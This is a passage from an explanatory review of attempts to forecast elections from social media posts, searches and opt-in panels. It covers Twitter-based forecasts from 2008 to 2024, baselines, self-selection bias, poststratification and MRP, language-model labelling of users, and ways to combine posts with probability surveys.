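| Colorado | wrong, 24.6 | right, 12.4 |
| Nevada | right, 2.1 | wrong, 4.7 |
| California | right, 3.8 | wrong, 6.3 |
| Kentucky | right, 39.6 | right, 1.2 |
| Delaware | wrong, 26.5 | wrong, 19.8 |

Each method picked the winner in three of the six races. Tossing a coin would do at least that well about two times in three. Given the same tweets, the two methods picked different winners in four of the six races, so a forecaster would have needed some other way to choose between them.

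Picking the right winner is also a poor measure of accuracy. In Kentucky, counting mentions picked the winner, Rand Paul, but was off by 39.6 points because he received about 95% of the mentions and 56% of the vote. In California, scoring sentiment was off by only 6.3 points but picked the loser.

Metaxas and colleagues argued that election forecasts should be compared with a stronger baseline than chance. Incumbents in US congressional elections win about nine times in ten, so anyone can pick most winners by always naming the incumbent. This method can't be used for Massachusetts, Kentucky or Delaware, where no sitting senator was running. Incumbents won in Colorado, Nevada and California, so always naming the incumbent would have picked all three winners, while counting mentions picked two and scoring sentiment picked one.

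Forecasts of candidates' vote shares can be compared with predicting a tie in every race. Predicting ties would have given an average error of about 4 points over the six races, since every winner got between 51% and 59% of the two-party vote. The average error was 17.1 points for counting mentions and 7.6 for scoring sentiment.

### Elections in 2011 and the baseline of the last result

In the meta-analysis, Gayo-Avello proposed that a forecast should also be more accurate than simply assuming every party will repeat its last result. This baseline shows how hard each election was to forecast and makes elections with different numbers of parties easier to compare. An average error of 2 points is small when two parties each have about half the vote, but large when a dozen parties average 8% each.

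| Election | Last result repeated | Counting mentions | Scoring sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| US president, 2008 (states analysed) | 5.9 | 15.9 | 13.1 |
| Germany, 2009 (without the Pirates) | 3.8 | 1.5 to 3.3 | – |
| US Senate, 2010 (six races) | 8.9 | 17.1 | 7.6 |
| Ireland, 2011 | 6.3 | 5.6 | 3.7 |
| Singapore, 2011 | 3.4 | 5.2 | – |
| Dutch Senate, 2011 | 2.4 | 0.9 to 1.3 | 2.0 |

Counting mentions did better than the baseline in Germany, Ireland and the Netherlands, and worse in the two American cases and Singapore. The Dutch forecast was the best and was competitive with traditional polls, although it used a single week of tweets. Adding sentiment and a poll-based correction for political leaning made the Dutch forecast worse.

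In Ireland, scoring sentiment reduced the error to 3.7 points, but that model was trained on polls for the same election, so the figure does not show how well tweets alone could predict the result. In Singapore, Skoric and colleagues followed about 13,000 politically engaged users, all located in the country. Singapore bans polls before elections, so a forecast from posts would be especially useful there, but the error was larger than that of simply assuming every party would repeat its last result. The tweets roughly indicated the national result but failed to predict local ones.

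Gayo-Avello thought the three successes could be due to chance or to decisions made after the result was known, and all the researchers who used the method had left out minor parties. But all three successes also came from countries where several established parties compete. News coverage, and therefore discussion of the news, may follow the size of such parties fairly closely. In a two-candidate race, a scandal or a national following can draw most of the attention to one candidate. Three elections are too few to test this explanation.

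The meta-analysis covered 14 attempts to predict elections from Twitter. Half had succeeded, a rate it described as seemingly close to chance. All 14 were written up after the election. The published record is probably more favourable than the full one, since researchers tend to report positive results and leave negative ones unpublished. If 20 teams each picked the winner of one race by tossing a coin, about 10 would be right, and if only those 10 published, coin tossing would appear to be right every time.

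### Gayo-Avello's eight flaws

In his other 2012 review, Gayo-Avello listed eight flaws in the research:

1. Researchers had not made predictions. They had shown, after the vote, how someone could have made one.
2. They compared their results with chance, although incumbents usually win.
3. They had no agreed way to count a "vote" on Twitter. Some counted tweets, some counted users, and others used various sentiment scores.
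4. They had no agreed result to compare with. Some used polls, some the popular vote, and others the seats each party won.
5. They applied ready-made sentiment tools without checking them, and most of these were only slightly better than guessing.
6. They treated all tweets as trustworthy, including rumours and propaganda.
7. They ignored demographics, although Twitter users were not a cross-section of voters.
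8. They ignored self-selection, although only politically active people produced the data.

Only the last two problems are about who is in the data. A researcher could fix both and still get a bad forecast because of the other six. Because of the first problem, a forecast could also appear to succeed even if the researcher ignored the last two. He advised researchers to forecast elections that had not happened yet, which they had plenty of chances to do. He called a method that did no better than naming the incumbent "a convoluted Rube Goldberg version of the baseline".

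The studies also differed in ways that made their results hard to compare. They collected tweets for between one week and three years before the vote. Only Gayo-Avello's own study and the one from Singapore checked whether users lived where the election was held. The German and Dutch studies could rely to some extent on language to identify local users, but English tweets about an American race can come from anywhere.

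### The 2016 presidential election

Anuta, Churchin and Luo (2017), in *Election Bias*, avoided several of these flaws. They located users in the United States, counted each user once, and compared their estimate with both the popular vote and the polls. They used about 3 million tweets by 750,000 people from an existing collection of tweets about the election.

A program scored the sentiment of every tweet. If a tweet named a candidate or that candidate's running mate, the program added the score to the user's total for that candidate. A tweet that named both sides counted toward both totals. The user's "vote" went to the candidate with the higher total, so someone who only attacked Clinton counted as a Trump voter. About a third of the users had equal totals and were assigned no vote.

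Of the rest, 52.4% "voted" for Trump. His actual share of the two-party vote was 49.0%, so the estimate was 3.4 points too high. The national polls the researchers collected underestimated him by 2.0 points on average over the campaign and by 1.0 in its last three months. Although Trump won the election, the Twitter estimate was wrong to put him ahead, because it was an estimate of the popular vote. Clinton won that vote, as most final polls had indicated.

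The collection ran from 13 July to 10 November, two days after the election, so tweets congratulating the winner could have raised Trump's total. A forecaster working before the vote would not have had those tweets.

The state results give some idea of what went wrong.

| State | Trump's two-party share | Estimate from Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| California | 34.7% | 48.8% |
| New York | 38.9% | 46.8% |
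| Minnesota | 49.2% | 49.3% |
| Pennsylvania | 50.6% | 50.8% |
| Ohio | 54.5% | 54.9% |
| Tennessee | 63.6% | 58.3% |

The estimates were excellent in close states and poor in lopsided ones, where they were too near 50%. Misread tweets would produce this pattern. If a classifier is right about each user with probability $a$, whichever side the user is on, a true share $p$ appears as

$$0.5 + (2a-1)(p-0.5)$$

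If the classifier's accuracy $a$ is 1, the estimated share is correct, and if $a$ is 0.5, every state looks tied. A straight line fitted to all nine states in the study has a slope of about 0.37, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 68%, the same as Cohen and Ruths measured for ordinary users. The good results in Minnesota and Pennsylvania are therefore weak evidence for the method, because the true shares there were about 50%, and a classifier that pulls every estimate towards 50% adds little error in such states.

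Besides misreading, possible causes include Trump supporters in California posting more than their numbers would suggest and the researchers placing some users in the wrong state. The line also puts Trump at about 52% in a tied state. Mistakes that affected both candidates equally would not shift a tie, so this 2-point tilt must come from something else, such as who tweeted, mistakes that favoured one candidate, or the tweets posted after the election.

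### Forecasts published before the vote

Two forecasters published before the vote, including the social media analyst who treated Scott Brown's lead in fans and followers as polling data. Mustafaraj and colleagues report that Coakley led a *Boston Globe* poll by 50% to 35% two weeks before the election, but that a poll a week later put her ahead by only 49% to 47%. In the last week Brown doubled his Twitter followers and quadrupled his Facebook fans.

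The analyst named the right winner, but Brown won by about 5 points, not in the rout the analyst had forecast. The forecast also relied on followers from all over the country. Counting tweets about the same race would have picked Coakley, and before the vote there was no good reason to prefer follower counts. The forecast does fit the direction of the polls, and a surge of national interest in a candidate may well accompany a surge at home, but one correct forecast can't establish that.

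The stronger case is PoSSUM, the simulated poll of X users. Cerina published five rounds of it on GitHub and X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. The last round, which covered 1,054 users between 17 and 26 October, gave Trump a 65% chance of winning and picked the right winner in 50 of the 51 contests (the states and Washington DC). Its state-level errors also leaned less to one side than those of most established pollsters.

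Someone who assumed that every state would vote as it had in 2020 would have got 45 right, because six states switched from Biden to Trump. PoSSUM made only one mistake, so it must have been right about at least five of those six, which is a real improvement on that baseline. But the six were close states that moved in the same direction, so they are closer to one test than six. A forecaster who correctly judged that the national mood had shifted a few points toward Trump since 2020 would have got most of them right.

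It is also hard to say how much the tweets contributed. Cerina used quotas and a statistical adjustment to make the sample resemble the electorate, and the model's instructions could include the 2020 result in the user's state. With these, even a modest amount of information from posts could produce a good forecast. The method has therefore had one success at forecasting a level, published in advance, in an election where much of the result could already be predicted from polls and past results.

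### Trends, and candidates the polls missed

Some of the best evidence for online data concerns changes in support. During the 2016 US campaign, researchers who estimated opinion on Twitter user by user found that it tracked the national polling averages and sometimes shifted before they did. Biased data can track changes in this way when the bias stays steady. But O'Connor and colleagues' sentiment scores did not follow the election polls in 2008, so tracking in one campaign does not guarantee it in another.

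Searches and page views can also show changes in interest, and they include people who never post. Yasseri and Bright examined Google searches and Wikipedia page views for three elections. In Iran in 2013, Hassan Rouhani was an outsider a month before the vote, but he won in the first round with 50.9%, compared with 42% in his most favourable poll. Search and page-view data both showed his late rise and large lead, though neither put the right candidate second.

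The same measures did worse in Germany and Britain. In the 2013 German election, Wikipedia views greatly overstated support for Alternative for Germany, a new party that got 4.7% of the vote, and Google searches overstated support for the Free Democrats, who lost all their seats. In the 2010 British election, searches for party names overstated support for the Liberal Democrats, but searches for the leaders' names ranked the main parties correctly. Yasseri and Bright suggest that people search more for new candidates than for familiar ones, whose views they already know. They analysed all three elections after the results were known.

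In November 2024, Călin Georgescu came first in the opening round of Romania's presidential election with about 23% of the vote, after a surge on TikTok. Polls had placed him far behind, and someone watching TikTok might have noticed him before the pollsters did. The Constitutional Court annulled the election in December, after intelligence documents described a coordinated online campaign on his behalf.

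A surge in online attention can be a good reason to include a candidate in the next poll, but it is a poor estimate of that candidate's vote. Germany's Pirate Party dominated online discussion and got 2% of the vote. Alternative for Germany was over-represented on Wikipedia and got 4.7%, while Rouhani's late rise ended in an outright majority. Before the vote, a forecaster could not have told these cases apart from online attention alone. Listing only the surges that ended in victory makes online attention look more predictive than it is.

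Evidence about US congressional races has a similar weakness. Researchers have linked candidates' shares of tweets to their results in House elections, but well-known candidates tend to attract both tweets and votes, so a forecaster needs to know how much tweets add to facts such as party and incumbency. Livne and colleagues tested this on about 700 candidates in the 2010 elections, as Gayo-Avello reports. Using such facts, they picked 81.5% of the winners. Adding the candidates' own tweets raised this to 83.8%, and adding the network of who followed whom raised it to about 88%. The study used candidates' accounts rather than the public's posts, so it did not depend on voters posting, but its method also cannot measure what voters think.

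The cases sort as follows:

| Election | Data | Published before the vote? | Level or trend | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US president, 2008 | Tweets | No | Level | Obama ahead in every state analysed |
| Germany, 2009 | Tweet counts | No | Level | Off by 1.5 to 3.3 points, or over 9 with the Pirates |
| Massachusetts, 2010 | Fans and followers | Yes | Level | Right winner, margin too large |
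| US Senate, 2010 | Tweets | No | Level | Three of six winners with either method |
| Ireland, Singapore and Dutch Senate, 2011 | Tweet counts | No | Level | Better than the last result in two of three |
| Iran, 2013 | Searches and page views | No | Trend | Showed the winner's late rise |
| US president, 2016 | Sentiment by user | No | Level | Trump 3.4 points too high |
| US president, 2016 | Opinion by user | No | Trend | Tracked or led polling averages |
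| US president, 2024 | Tweets read by a language model | Yes | Level | 50 of 51 contests right |

Most of the evidence is about levels of support, which self-selection distorts most, and comes from researchers who already knew the election result. Trends in support look more promising, but nobody in these cases published one as a forecast before the election.

### How much of the error comes from self-selection

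The German dispute was about choices made after the vote, namely which dates to count and which parties to include. Changing the dates more than doubled the error, even though the same people were still on Twitter. Leaving out the Pirate Party hid an error that came mostly from self-selection, since people who cared about that party were far more likely to write about it than other voters were to write about theirs. Judging the method by the six-party result would therefore have made self-selection seem harmless.

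In the six Senate races of 2010, most of the error came from counting every mention of a candidate as support. Scoring the sentiment of the same tweets instead cut the average error from 17.1 points to 7.6. Some of that improvement may not come from measuring support better, because poor classifiers push estimates towards 50% and these races were fairly close. The remaining error combines misread tweets, self-selection and users who lived in other states, and the results alone are not enough to tell how much each contributed.

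Some people declared their 2008 votes on Twitter, which allows a partial check of the word lists used to classify voters. Of the users classified as Obama voters, 88.8% had voted for him, but only 17.7% of those classified as McCain voters had voted for McCain. Gayo-Avello concluded that the errors were too unequal to cancel out.

Self-selection could produce much of that imbalance by itself. Suppose 90 of 100 users voted for Obama and 10 for McCain, and a classifier correctly labels 70% of each group. It labels 66 people as Obama voters, 63 of them correctly, and 34 as McCain voters, 7 of them correctly. Its Obama labels are then right about 95% of the time and its McCain labels about 21%, even though it classifies both groups equally well. The gap arises because the sample has so few McCain voters that the 27 misclassified Obama voters outnumber them.

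The mistakes also lower Obama's share from 90% to 66%, which makes the sample look more balanced than it is. In the real data, Obama's share of the declared votes was at least 15 points above his election result in every state, so a perfect classifier applied to these users would have overstated his support by at least that much. The crude classifier's average error across the whole dataset was 13.1 points. This comparison is rough, because the users who declared their votes may have favored Obama more than the rest did. But it suggests that better sentiment analysis alone could have made the 2008 forecast worse, by removing mistakes that happened to offset part of the self-selection bias.

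## Ways to correct for the missing voices

A forecaster can count each user once, remove accounts that don't belong to voters, and reweight the remaining users to match the electorate by age, sex and location. These steps don't correct for people who stay silent because of whom they support. To correct for that silence, the forecaster needs information about votes from outside the posts.

### Counting people instead of accounts

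Counting each user once requires only the account names, but the researcher must decide how to count people who change their minds. Anuta and colleagues added up the sentiment of each user's tweets over four months, so someone who abandoned Clinton in October could still count as her supporter because of tweets from July. Using only recent posts avoids this but leaves less text for judging each person's opinion.

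Once each user counts only once, reposts distort the results little, and deleting them can remove real people. If Ruth's only contribution is a repost of one of Hale's speeches, a researcher who deletes every duplicate also deletes Ruth. The remaining risk is that one operator runs many accounts, and removing those accounts requires a test that can tell them from real people's accounts. For PoSSUM, the simulated poll of X users, Cerina asked GPT-4o whether each account belonged to a real person or to some other entity, and dropped the organisations and bots.

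A test for fake accounts can do more harm than the accounts themselves, because real users usually far outnumber them. Suppose 10,000 real users split evenly for and against Dorsey, and an operator adds 100 fake supporters of Dorsey. If the forecaster leaves them in, Dorsey has 50.5%. Now suppose a detector removes 90 of the fakes but also wrongly removes 5% of the real users, or 500 people. If 400 of those 500 support Dorsey, because his supporters post in the rapid, repetitive way that detectors look for, his share falls to 48.5%, about three times as far from the true 50% as before.

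### Poststratification

Poststratification corrects for groups that are too large or too small in the data. The researcher divides people into cells, such as age bands, estimates support within each cell, and averages the cells according to their size in the electorate:

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\sum_j N_j\,\hat{y}_j}{\sum_j N_j}$$

Here $\hat{y}_j$ is the candidate's estimated support in cell $j$, and $N_j$ is the number of voters in that cell. The researcher needs to know which cell each user belongs to and how many voters each cell contains.

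In Gayo-Avello's data from 2008, people under 45 were 78% of the users but 47% of voters. Suppose the governor's race has the same imbalance and 1,000 people post about it. Suppose also that 40% of those under 45 and 60% of those 45 and older support Hale.

| Age | Users | Hale's support | Share of the electorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–44 | 780 | 40% | 47% |
| 45 and over | 220 | 60% | 53% |

Counting each user once gives Hale 444 supporters out of 1,000, or 44.4%. Poststratification raises her share to 0.47 × 40 + 0.53 × 60, or 50.6%, which changes the apparent winner. The weighted estimate is less stable because each older user counts four times as much as each younger one. By Kish's formula, it is about as precise as an estimate from 640 equally weighted users.

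Few people state their age in their posts, so researchers have to infer it from names, photographs and writing, and every mistake weakens the correction. Suppose a model puts 80% of each age group in the right band. The "older" cell then contains 176 older users and 156 younger ones, and Hale's support in that cell appears to be 51% instead of 60%. The weighted estimate becomes 46.2%, so the correction recovers less than a third of the 6.2 points it should.

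Some traits are much harder to infer than others. Cerina and Duch (2023), in *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, had GPT-3.5 and paid online workers label the same few thousand Twitter users from their profiles and last 10 tweets. They compared the labels with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Only state, sex and 2020 vote came close to 0.67, a common minimum for trusting such labels. On household income, the model and the workers agreed no more than expected by chance. Nobody asked the users themselves, so even high agreement could mean that the model and the workers shared stereotypes.

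### Multilevel regression and the Xbox poll

Age alone rarely explains why a sample is skewed, but adding traits soon leaves too few people in each cell. Multilevel regression with poststratification, usually called MRP, deals with this by estimating support in every cell from a single model. A simplified version is

$$\Pr(\text{supports the candidate}) = \text{logit}^{-1}\left(\beta_0 + \beta_1 x_{\text{state}} + b_{\text{state}} + b_{\text{age}} + b_{\text{sex}} + \dots\right)$$

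The function $\text{logit}^{-1}$ turns any number into a probability. The term $x_{\text{state}}$ is the party's share of the state's vote at the last election, and each $b$ is the effect of belonging to one category, such as being over 65. The model can estimate how 70-year-old women in Wyoming will vote, even if none of them are in the data, by combining the effects it has estimated for women, older people and Wyoming.

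The model also pulls the effects of small categories towards zero, which keeps a handful of people from producing an extreme estimate. In a rough version, a group of $n$ people gets a weight of $n/(n+20)$ and the general pattern gets the rest. If the general pattern is 50% support for Hale and all five people in a group support her, the estimate for that group is 60% rather than 100%. If 70% of a group of 500 support her, the estimate is 69%.

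An analyst still has to decide which traits interact, for example whether young men differ from young women by more than the separate effects of age and sex would suggest. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) calls MRP and its extensions the dominant statistical approach to inferring votes from demographics, and notes that the number of possible combinations grows rapidly with each added trait.

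The best-known success with a very skewed sample is a poll on the Xbox games console before the 2012 US presidential election. *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2013) covers 750,148 interviews with 345,858 players over the last 45 days of the campaign. Men were 93% of the sample but 47% of the electorate, and people aged 18 to 29 were 65% of the sample but 19% of the electorate. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, but Barack Obama won with 52% of the two-party vote.

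The researchers divided voters into 176,256 cells by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote, with about two respondents per cell. They took the size of each cell from exit polls of 101,638 voters in 2008, so the calculation used only data available before the 2012 election. After multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), the estimate on the day before the vote was 0.6 points from the national result. The average error across the 50 states and Washington DC was 2.5 points. The adjusted figures also followed the average of conventional polls through the campaign, and in the last days they were closer to the result than the polling average.

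But the researchers asked the Xbox respondents how they would vote, rather than relying on what they volunteered in posts. An undecided or lukewarm voter could answer with one press of a button without risking their reputation, while someone like Ruth has to write something her friends will read. Players could answer only once a day, which limited the influence of enthusiasts. They also reported their own age, party and past vote, so the researchers did not have to guess. The adjusted estimates appeared after the election too, although the researchers had collected the answers before it.

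### Where weighting fails

Poststratification assumes that, within each cell, the people in the data vote like the people who are missing. If Dorsey's supporters are twice as likely to post as Hale's in every age group, this assumption is wrong in every cell. If every group is actually evenly split, each will appear to be 67% for Dorsey, and the average will be 67% however the groups are weighted. Finer age bands, more users or a perfect age classifier would not change this result.

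Weighting can help if the researcher knows something closely tied to the vote. Suppose the last election was a tie, and Dorsey now has the support of 90% of his own party's previous voters and 10% of the other party's. If his supporters are still twice as likely to post, he appears to have 95% of the first group and 18% of the second. Weighting the two groups equally puts him at 56%, which cuts the error from 17 points to about 6. Past vote and party probably accounted for much of the correction in the Xbox poll. Lohr and Brick's correction of the *Literary Digest* poll also relied on past votes and still left a large error.

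Cerina and Duch call this problem "online selection", meaning that a person's chance of being on a site depends on how they vote as well as on their demographic group. They simulated 150 populations of a million people each and drew samples with this bias. Ordinary MRP was about 9 percentage points more biased on these samples than on random ones. Its 90% intervals, which should contain the true value nine times in ten, contained it less than half the time.

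### Borrowing the level of support from polls

Their remedy changes the regression by a constant. If $n_1$ users in the data support a candidate out of $N_1$ supporters in the electorate, and $n_0$ users in the data don't support the candidate out of $N_0$ such people in the electorate, the constant is

$$\log\left(\frac{n_1/N_1}{n_0/N_0}\right)$$

In the example of 10,000 supporters on each side, 2,000 of Dorsey's and 1,000 of Hale's post, which are rates of 20% and 10%. The constant is therefore the logarithm of 2. Subtracting it from the logarithm of Dorsey's odds halves the odds, which turns 2 to 1 into 1 to 1, or 50%. In the simulations, this correction reduced the extra bias from about 9 points to 1.5.

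However, $N_1$ is the number the forecaster is trying to predict. Cerina and Duch took it from FiveThirtyEight's national forecasts, which rest largely on polls. If the polls put Dorsey at 47% when his true support is 50%, the estimate from the corrected posts will also be about 47%. The method therefore can't independently estimate who is ahead nationally, but the posts can add information about how a known level of national support divides between states.

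Cerina and Duch tested this on the 2020 presidential election. They collected about 3 million tweets that mentioned Biden or Trump, by 492,539 users, and obtained labels for several samples of these users. They applied the corrected MRP and compared the estimated Republican lead in each state with the actual lead. The errors below are root mean squared errors, a kind of average that gives extra weight to large misses. A 6-point error in the lead corresponds to an error of about 3 points in one candidate's share.

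| Source of the data | People | Typical error in a state's lead | Average tilt towards Biden | 90% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 reading up to 10 tweets | 4,453 | 6 points | 5 points | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 reading up to 5 tweets | 29,276 | 10 points | 9 points | 14% |
| Paid workers reading up to 10 tweets | 4,293 | 11 points | 9 points | 47% |
| The paid workers' own votes | 2,492 | 9 points | none | 84% |

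FiveThirtyEight's forecasts had a typical error of 5 points, so the best Twitter sample was nearly as accurate. The correction greatly reduced the samples' lean towards Biden but did not remove it. Before the correction, 69% of the users whom the model and the paid workers both assigned to the same main candidate were Biden voters, while Biden won 52% of the two-party vote.

The largest sample had one of the largest errors and by far the most misleading intervals. This fits Meng's Big Data Paradox, although the model also had less text about each of those users. A simpler method, shifting every state's 2016 result by the true national change, had a typical error of 3 points, which was better than any of the Twitter samples. No forecaster could have known the true change in advance, but the small error shows how little room there was for posts to improve on the last result.

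GPT-3.5's training data ran to September 2021, so the model may have learned the result of the 2020 election and labelled users in ways that fitted it. That could explain why its labels gave better estimates than the paid workers' labels of the same people. The model and the workers seldom disagreed about which candidate someone supported. Of the 2,197 users the workers labelled as Biden voters, the model labelled 50 as Trump voters and 234 as non-voters. Most of the uncertainty was therefore about turnout, which is even harder to judge from posts than party.

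Posts could also track changes in opinion between polls if their bias stayed steady. Over the last 30 days of the 2020 campaign, daily estimates from the best Twitter sample had a correlation of 0.83 with the polling average for Biden but only 0.2 for Trump. Trump's polling average moved by less than two points in that time, so there was little change to detect.

### Guessing past votes from posts

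For the 2024 election, Cerina's PoSSUM filled quotas and applied MRP using the traits and 2020 votes that GPT-4o inferred for each X user. It did not borrow the national level of support. PoSSUM picked the right winner in 50 of 51 contests, but its estimates of the margins were less impressive.

The typical error in the estimated Republican lead was 7.3 points across all the states and about 3 points in the seven most competitive ones. The largest errors were in lopsided states, where the estimates were too close to the national average. Only 61% of the results fell inside the 90% intervals. On average, the estimates understated Trump's lead by 2.6 points, even though Republicans wrote most of the political posts on X by then.

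PoSSUM's estimates, based on about 1,000 users whom nobody interviewed, had errors similar in size to those of conventional pollsters. Its typical error was half a point smaller than that of the *New York Times* and Siena College, and 2.2 points larger than that of AtlasIntel, one of the most accurate pollsters that year. Each comparison covers only the states where both had published estimates.

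The errors were much larger within some groups. Polls showed Hispanic voters' margin moving about 19 points towards Trump since 2020, while PoSSUM showed a move of 1 point. Cerina suggests that GPT-4o may have classed right-leaning Hispanic users as white, either because they didn't fit its stereotype of a Hispanic person or because it treated support for Republicans as a sign that a user wasn't from a minority. If so, the Hispanic sample was missing the voters who had changed sides, and weighting it up to Hispanic voters' share of the electorate gave more influence to unrepresentative users. This error probably contributed to PoSSUM's one wrong call, Nevada.

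Cerina's poll overstated support for minor candidates, as often happens online. With all five rounds pooled, its estimates in the average state were 3.6 points too high for Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and 3 points too high for Cornel West. Their supporters may have been unusually active on X, or the model may have relied on polls from its training period, when both candidates looked stronger. Kennedy also endorsed Trump after the model's training ended, and the instructions didn't mention the endorsement.

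### Borrowing the bias from the last election

Some surveys try to choose a representative sample before asking any questions. For the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 American adults, the polling company YouGov draws a random adult from census data and then finds the member of its online panel who most resembles that person in sex, race and other traits. In June 2026, Chooi examined how well this matching had worked for the 2024 election. In the matched sample, Harris's share was typically off by 5 points per state. Trump's was typically off by 13 points and was almost always too low. Counting everyone who answered "I'm not sure" as a Trump voter reduced the shortfall but did not remove it.

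Chooi calculated the effective sample size in each state from the data defect correlation.

| State | People interviewed | Effective sample size | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 4,222 | 19 | 99.55% |
| California | 4,035 | 13 | 99.67% |
| Florida | 3,543 | 17 | 99.53% |
| Alaska | 117 | 18 | 84.72% |
| Wyoming | 88 | 17 | 80.60% |

The effective sample size was between 12 and 27 in every state. Judging from the figures, Chooi applied one average correlation everywhere, and the survey reached a similar share of voters in most states, so the near-uniform result comes largely from the calculation and doesn't mean that Wyoming and Texas had equally good data. Still, a random sample of 17 people has a typical error of 12 points, close to the 13 that Chooi observed for Trump. An effective size of 1,000 in Pennsylvania would require about 130,000 respondents, more than twice as many as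 the survey interviewed nationwide.

These figures describe the matched sample before weighting. The survey's published weights remove most of the error, but they use the 2024 result, so no forecaster could have applied them before the vote. Chooi proposes estimating the missing voters from an earlier election instead. Subtracting the error implied by the 2016 correlation cut the typical error in the estimates for Trump from 13 points to 5.

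The correction worked because the correlation was almost the same in 2016 and 2024 (about −0.0045 and −0.0044 among all respondents), with the same candidate and survey series. Chooi also tested it after the 2024 result was known. Posting on X has been less stable, since the party that posted more changed between 2020 and 2024.

### Joining posts to a probability survey

A survey can measure how often each candidate's supporters post if it asks people both how they will vote and whether they post about politics. Suppose a survey of 2,000 voters finds 1,000 supporters of each candidate, and 100 of Hale's and 200 of Dorsey's have posted about the race. The posting rates are then 10% and 20%, so the forecaster can weight each Hale supporter who posted by 1/0.1, or 10, and each Dorsey supporter who posted by 1/0.2, or 5. With these weights, the 1,000 Hale posters and 2,000 Dorsey posters in the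 earlier example each count as 10,000 supporters, and the race is tied again.

This correction is imprecise because it depends on 300 people. Chance alone could put the ratio of the two posting rates anywhere from about 1.6 to 2.5, so Dorsey's corrected share could be between 44% and 56%. The survey alone gives a narrower range for his support, 48% to 52%, so the forecaster would do better to publish the survey and ignore the posts when estimating one national or statewide figure. The posts are useful for estimates that the survey is too small to provide, such as support in one county, but only if the ratio is about the same in every county.

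Kawano and colleagues compared methods of this kind in an August 2026 review of non-probability samples. They treated 1.5 million census records from California as the whole population and estimated how many people in each of 281 areas had public health insurance for those on low incomes. In each of 100 trials, they drew a probability sample of about 7,000 people and a self-selected one of about 74,000. Whether someone entered the self-selected sample depended on income, but the methods could adjust only for age, race and sex. The same problem arises on social media when people's decision to post depends on how they vote.

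The researchers set the bias at three levels, modelled on real opt-in surveys. The self-selected sample was wrong by 3, 6 or 19 points before any correction. The table gives the typical error in an area, converted from the mean squared errors they reported.

| Method | 3-point bias | 6-point bias | 19-point bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability sample alone, with a regression model | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
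| MRP on the self-selected sample | 3.5 | 5.5 | 17.5 |
| Both samples, weighted by age, race and sex | 3.3 | 5.4 | 16.8 |
| Both samples, weighted by age, race, sex and the outcome | 2.2 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Self-selected sample, discounted when it disagrees | 3.3 | 5.0 | 5.7 |

When the bias was small, almost any method could get useful information from the larger, self-selected sample. When it was 19 points, MRP and demographic weighting were about three times less accurate than using the small probability sample alone, and almost none of their 95% intervals contained the true value. The only method that still gained from the self-selected data used a probability sample that had also recorded the outcome. For an election, that sample would be a poll asking people how they will vote.

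The bias in political posts can be even larger. Törnberg's figures for X in 2020 imply an error of about 26 points in the Democrats' two-party share. The simulation also favored the probability sample by assuming it had no nonresponse. If a real poll missed some of Trump's voters, correcting the posts with it would carry over that error.

The method in the last row of the table uses the self-selected sample as a starting assumption, which the probability sample then updates. The researchers count each self-selected person as a fraction of a person, so that the 74,000 of them don't overwhelm the 7,000 in the probability sample. At a fraction of 0.05, for example, 10,000 people count as 500. Kawano and colleagues set the fraction by comparing the two samples, and it falls towards zero as the samples diverge. When the bias is large, the method therefore ignores the self-selected data, and the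 forecaster is no worse off than with the poll alone.

Nandram and Rao (2023), in *Bayesian Predictive Inference When Integrating a Non-probability Sample and a Probability Sample*, also discounted one sample in this way and found that combining the two gave better estimates than the probability sample alone. Their example used body mass index in eight Californian counties and treated six of the counties as the self-selected sample, so it did not involve people who chose whether to take part. They add that the non-probability sample is of no use if the probability sample is large.

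A researcher can also link survey respondents to their accounts, as Pew did, if enough of them agree to share their account names. The survey then provides each user's real age and vote, which the researcher can use to measure how often a model estimates these incorrectly.

### What a forecaster should report

Forecasters who use social media posts should publish enough information for readers to judge the forecast without having to trust them. They should give the number of users left after each filter, which matters more than the number of posts. Two million posts might come from 60,000 accounts, of which 45,000 belonged to identifiable people and 9,000 gave a location in the state. Forecasters should also say how many of those users had their age, sex or vote guessed by a model, and how accurate the model was on ordinary people whose answers were known.

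Researchers can measure how concentrated posting is by calculating the share of posts written by the busiest 1% and 10% of users, which takes a few minutes. They can just as quickly produce one forecast that counts each user once and another that counts each post once. If a candidate has 52% in one forecast and 38% in the other, readers should see both figures. Publishing the estimate before and after weighting also shows how much of it comes from the posts and how much from the adjustment.

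The most informative check on an election forecast based on social media posts is a comparison with a probability survey taken in the same week. If the forecast puts a candidate at 44% and the survey puts her at 51%, the 7-point gap is a better guide to the forecast's accuracy than a margin of error based on the number of users, which would be less than half a point for 50,000 users in an even race. The forecaster should also state whether the model used polls or past results, because a forecast whose level of support comes from polls can't be used to confirm them.

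Before collecting any posts, the forecaster can publish the keywords, the list of candidates, the collection period and the rules for removing accounts. The forecaster should then publish the forecast before the vote, somewhere that records the time, as Cerina did on GitHub and X. Fixing the candidates and dates in advance would have prevented the dispute over the 2009 German election. The forecaster should also name the baseline the forecast has to beat, such as the last result or the current polling average, and keep the forecast online even if it turns out to be wrong.
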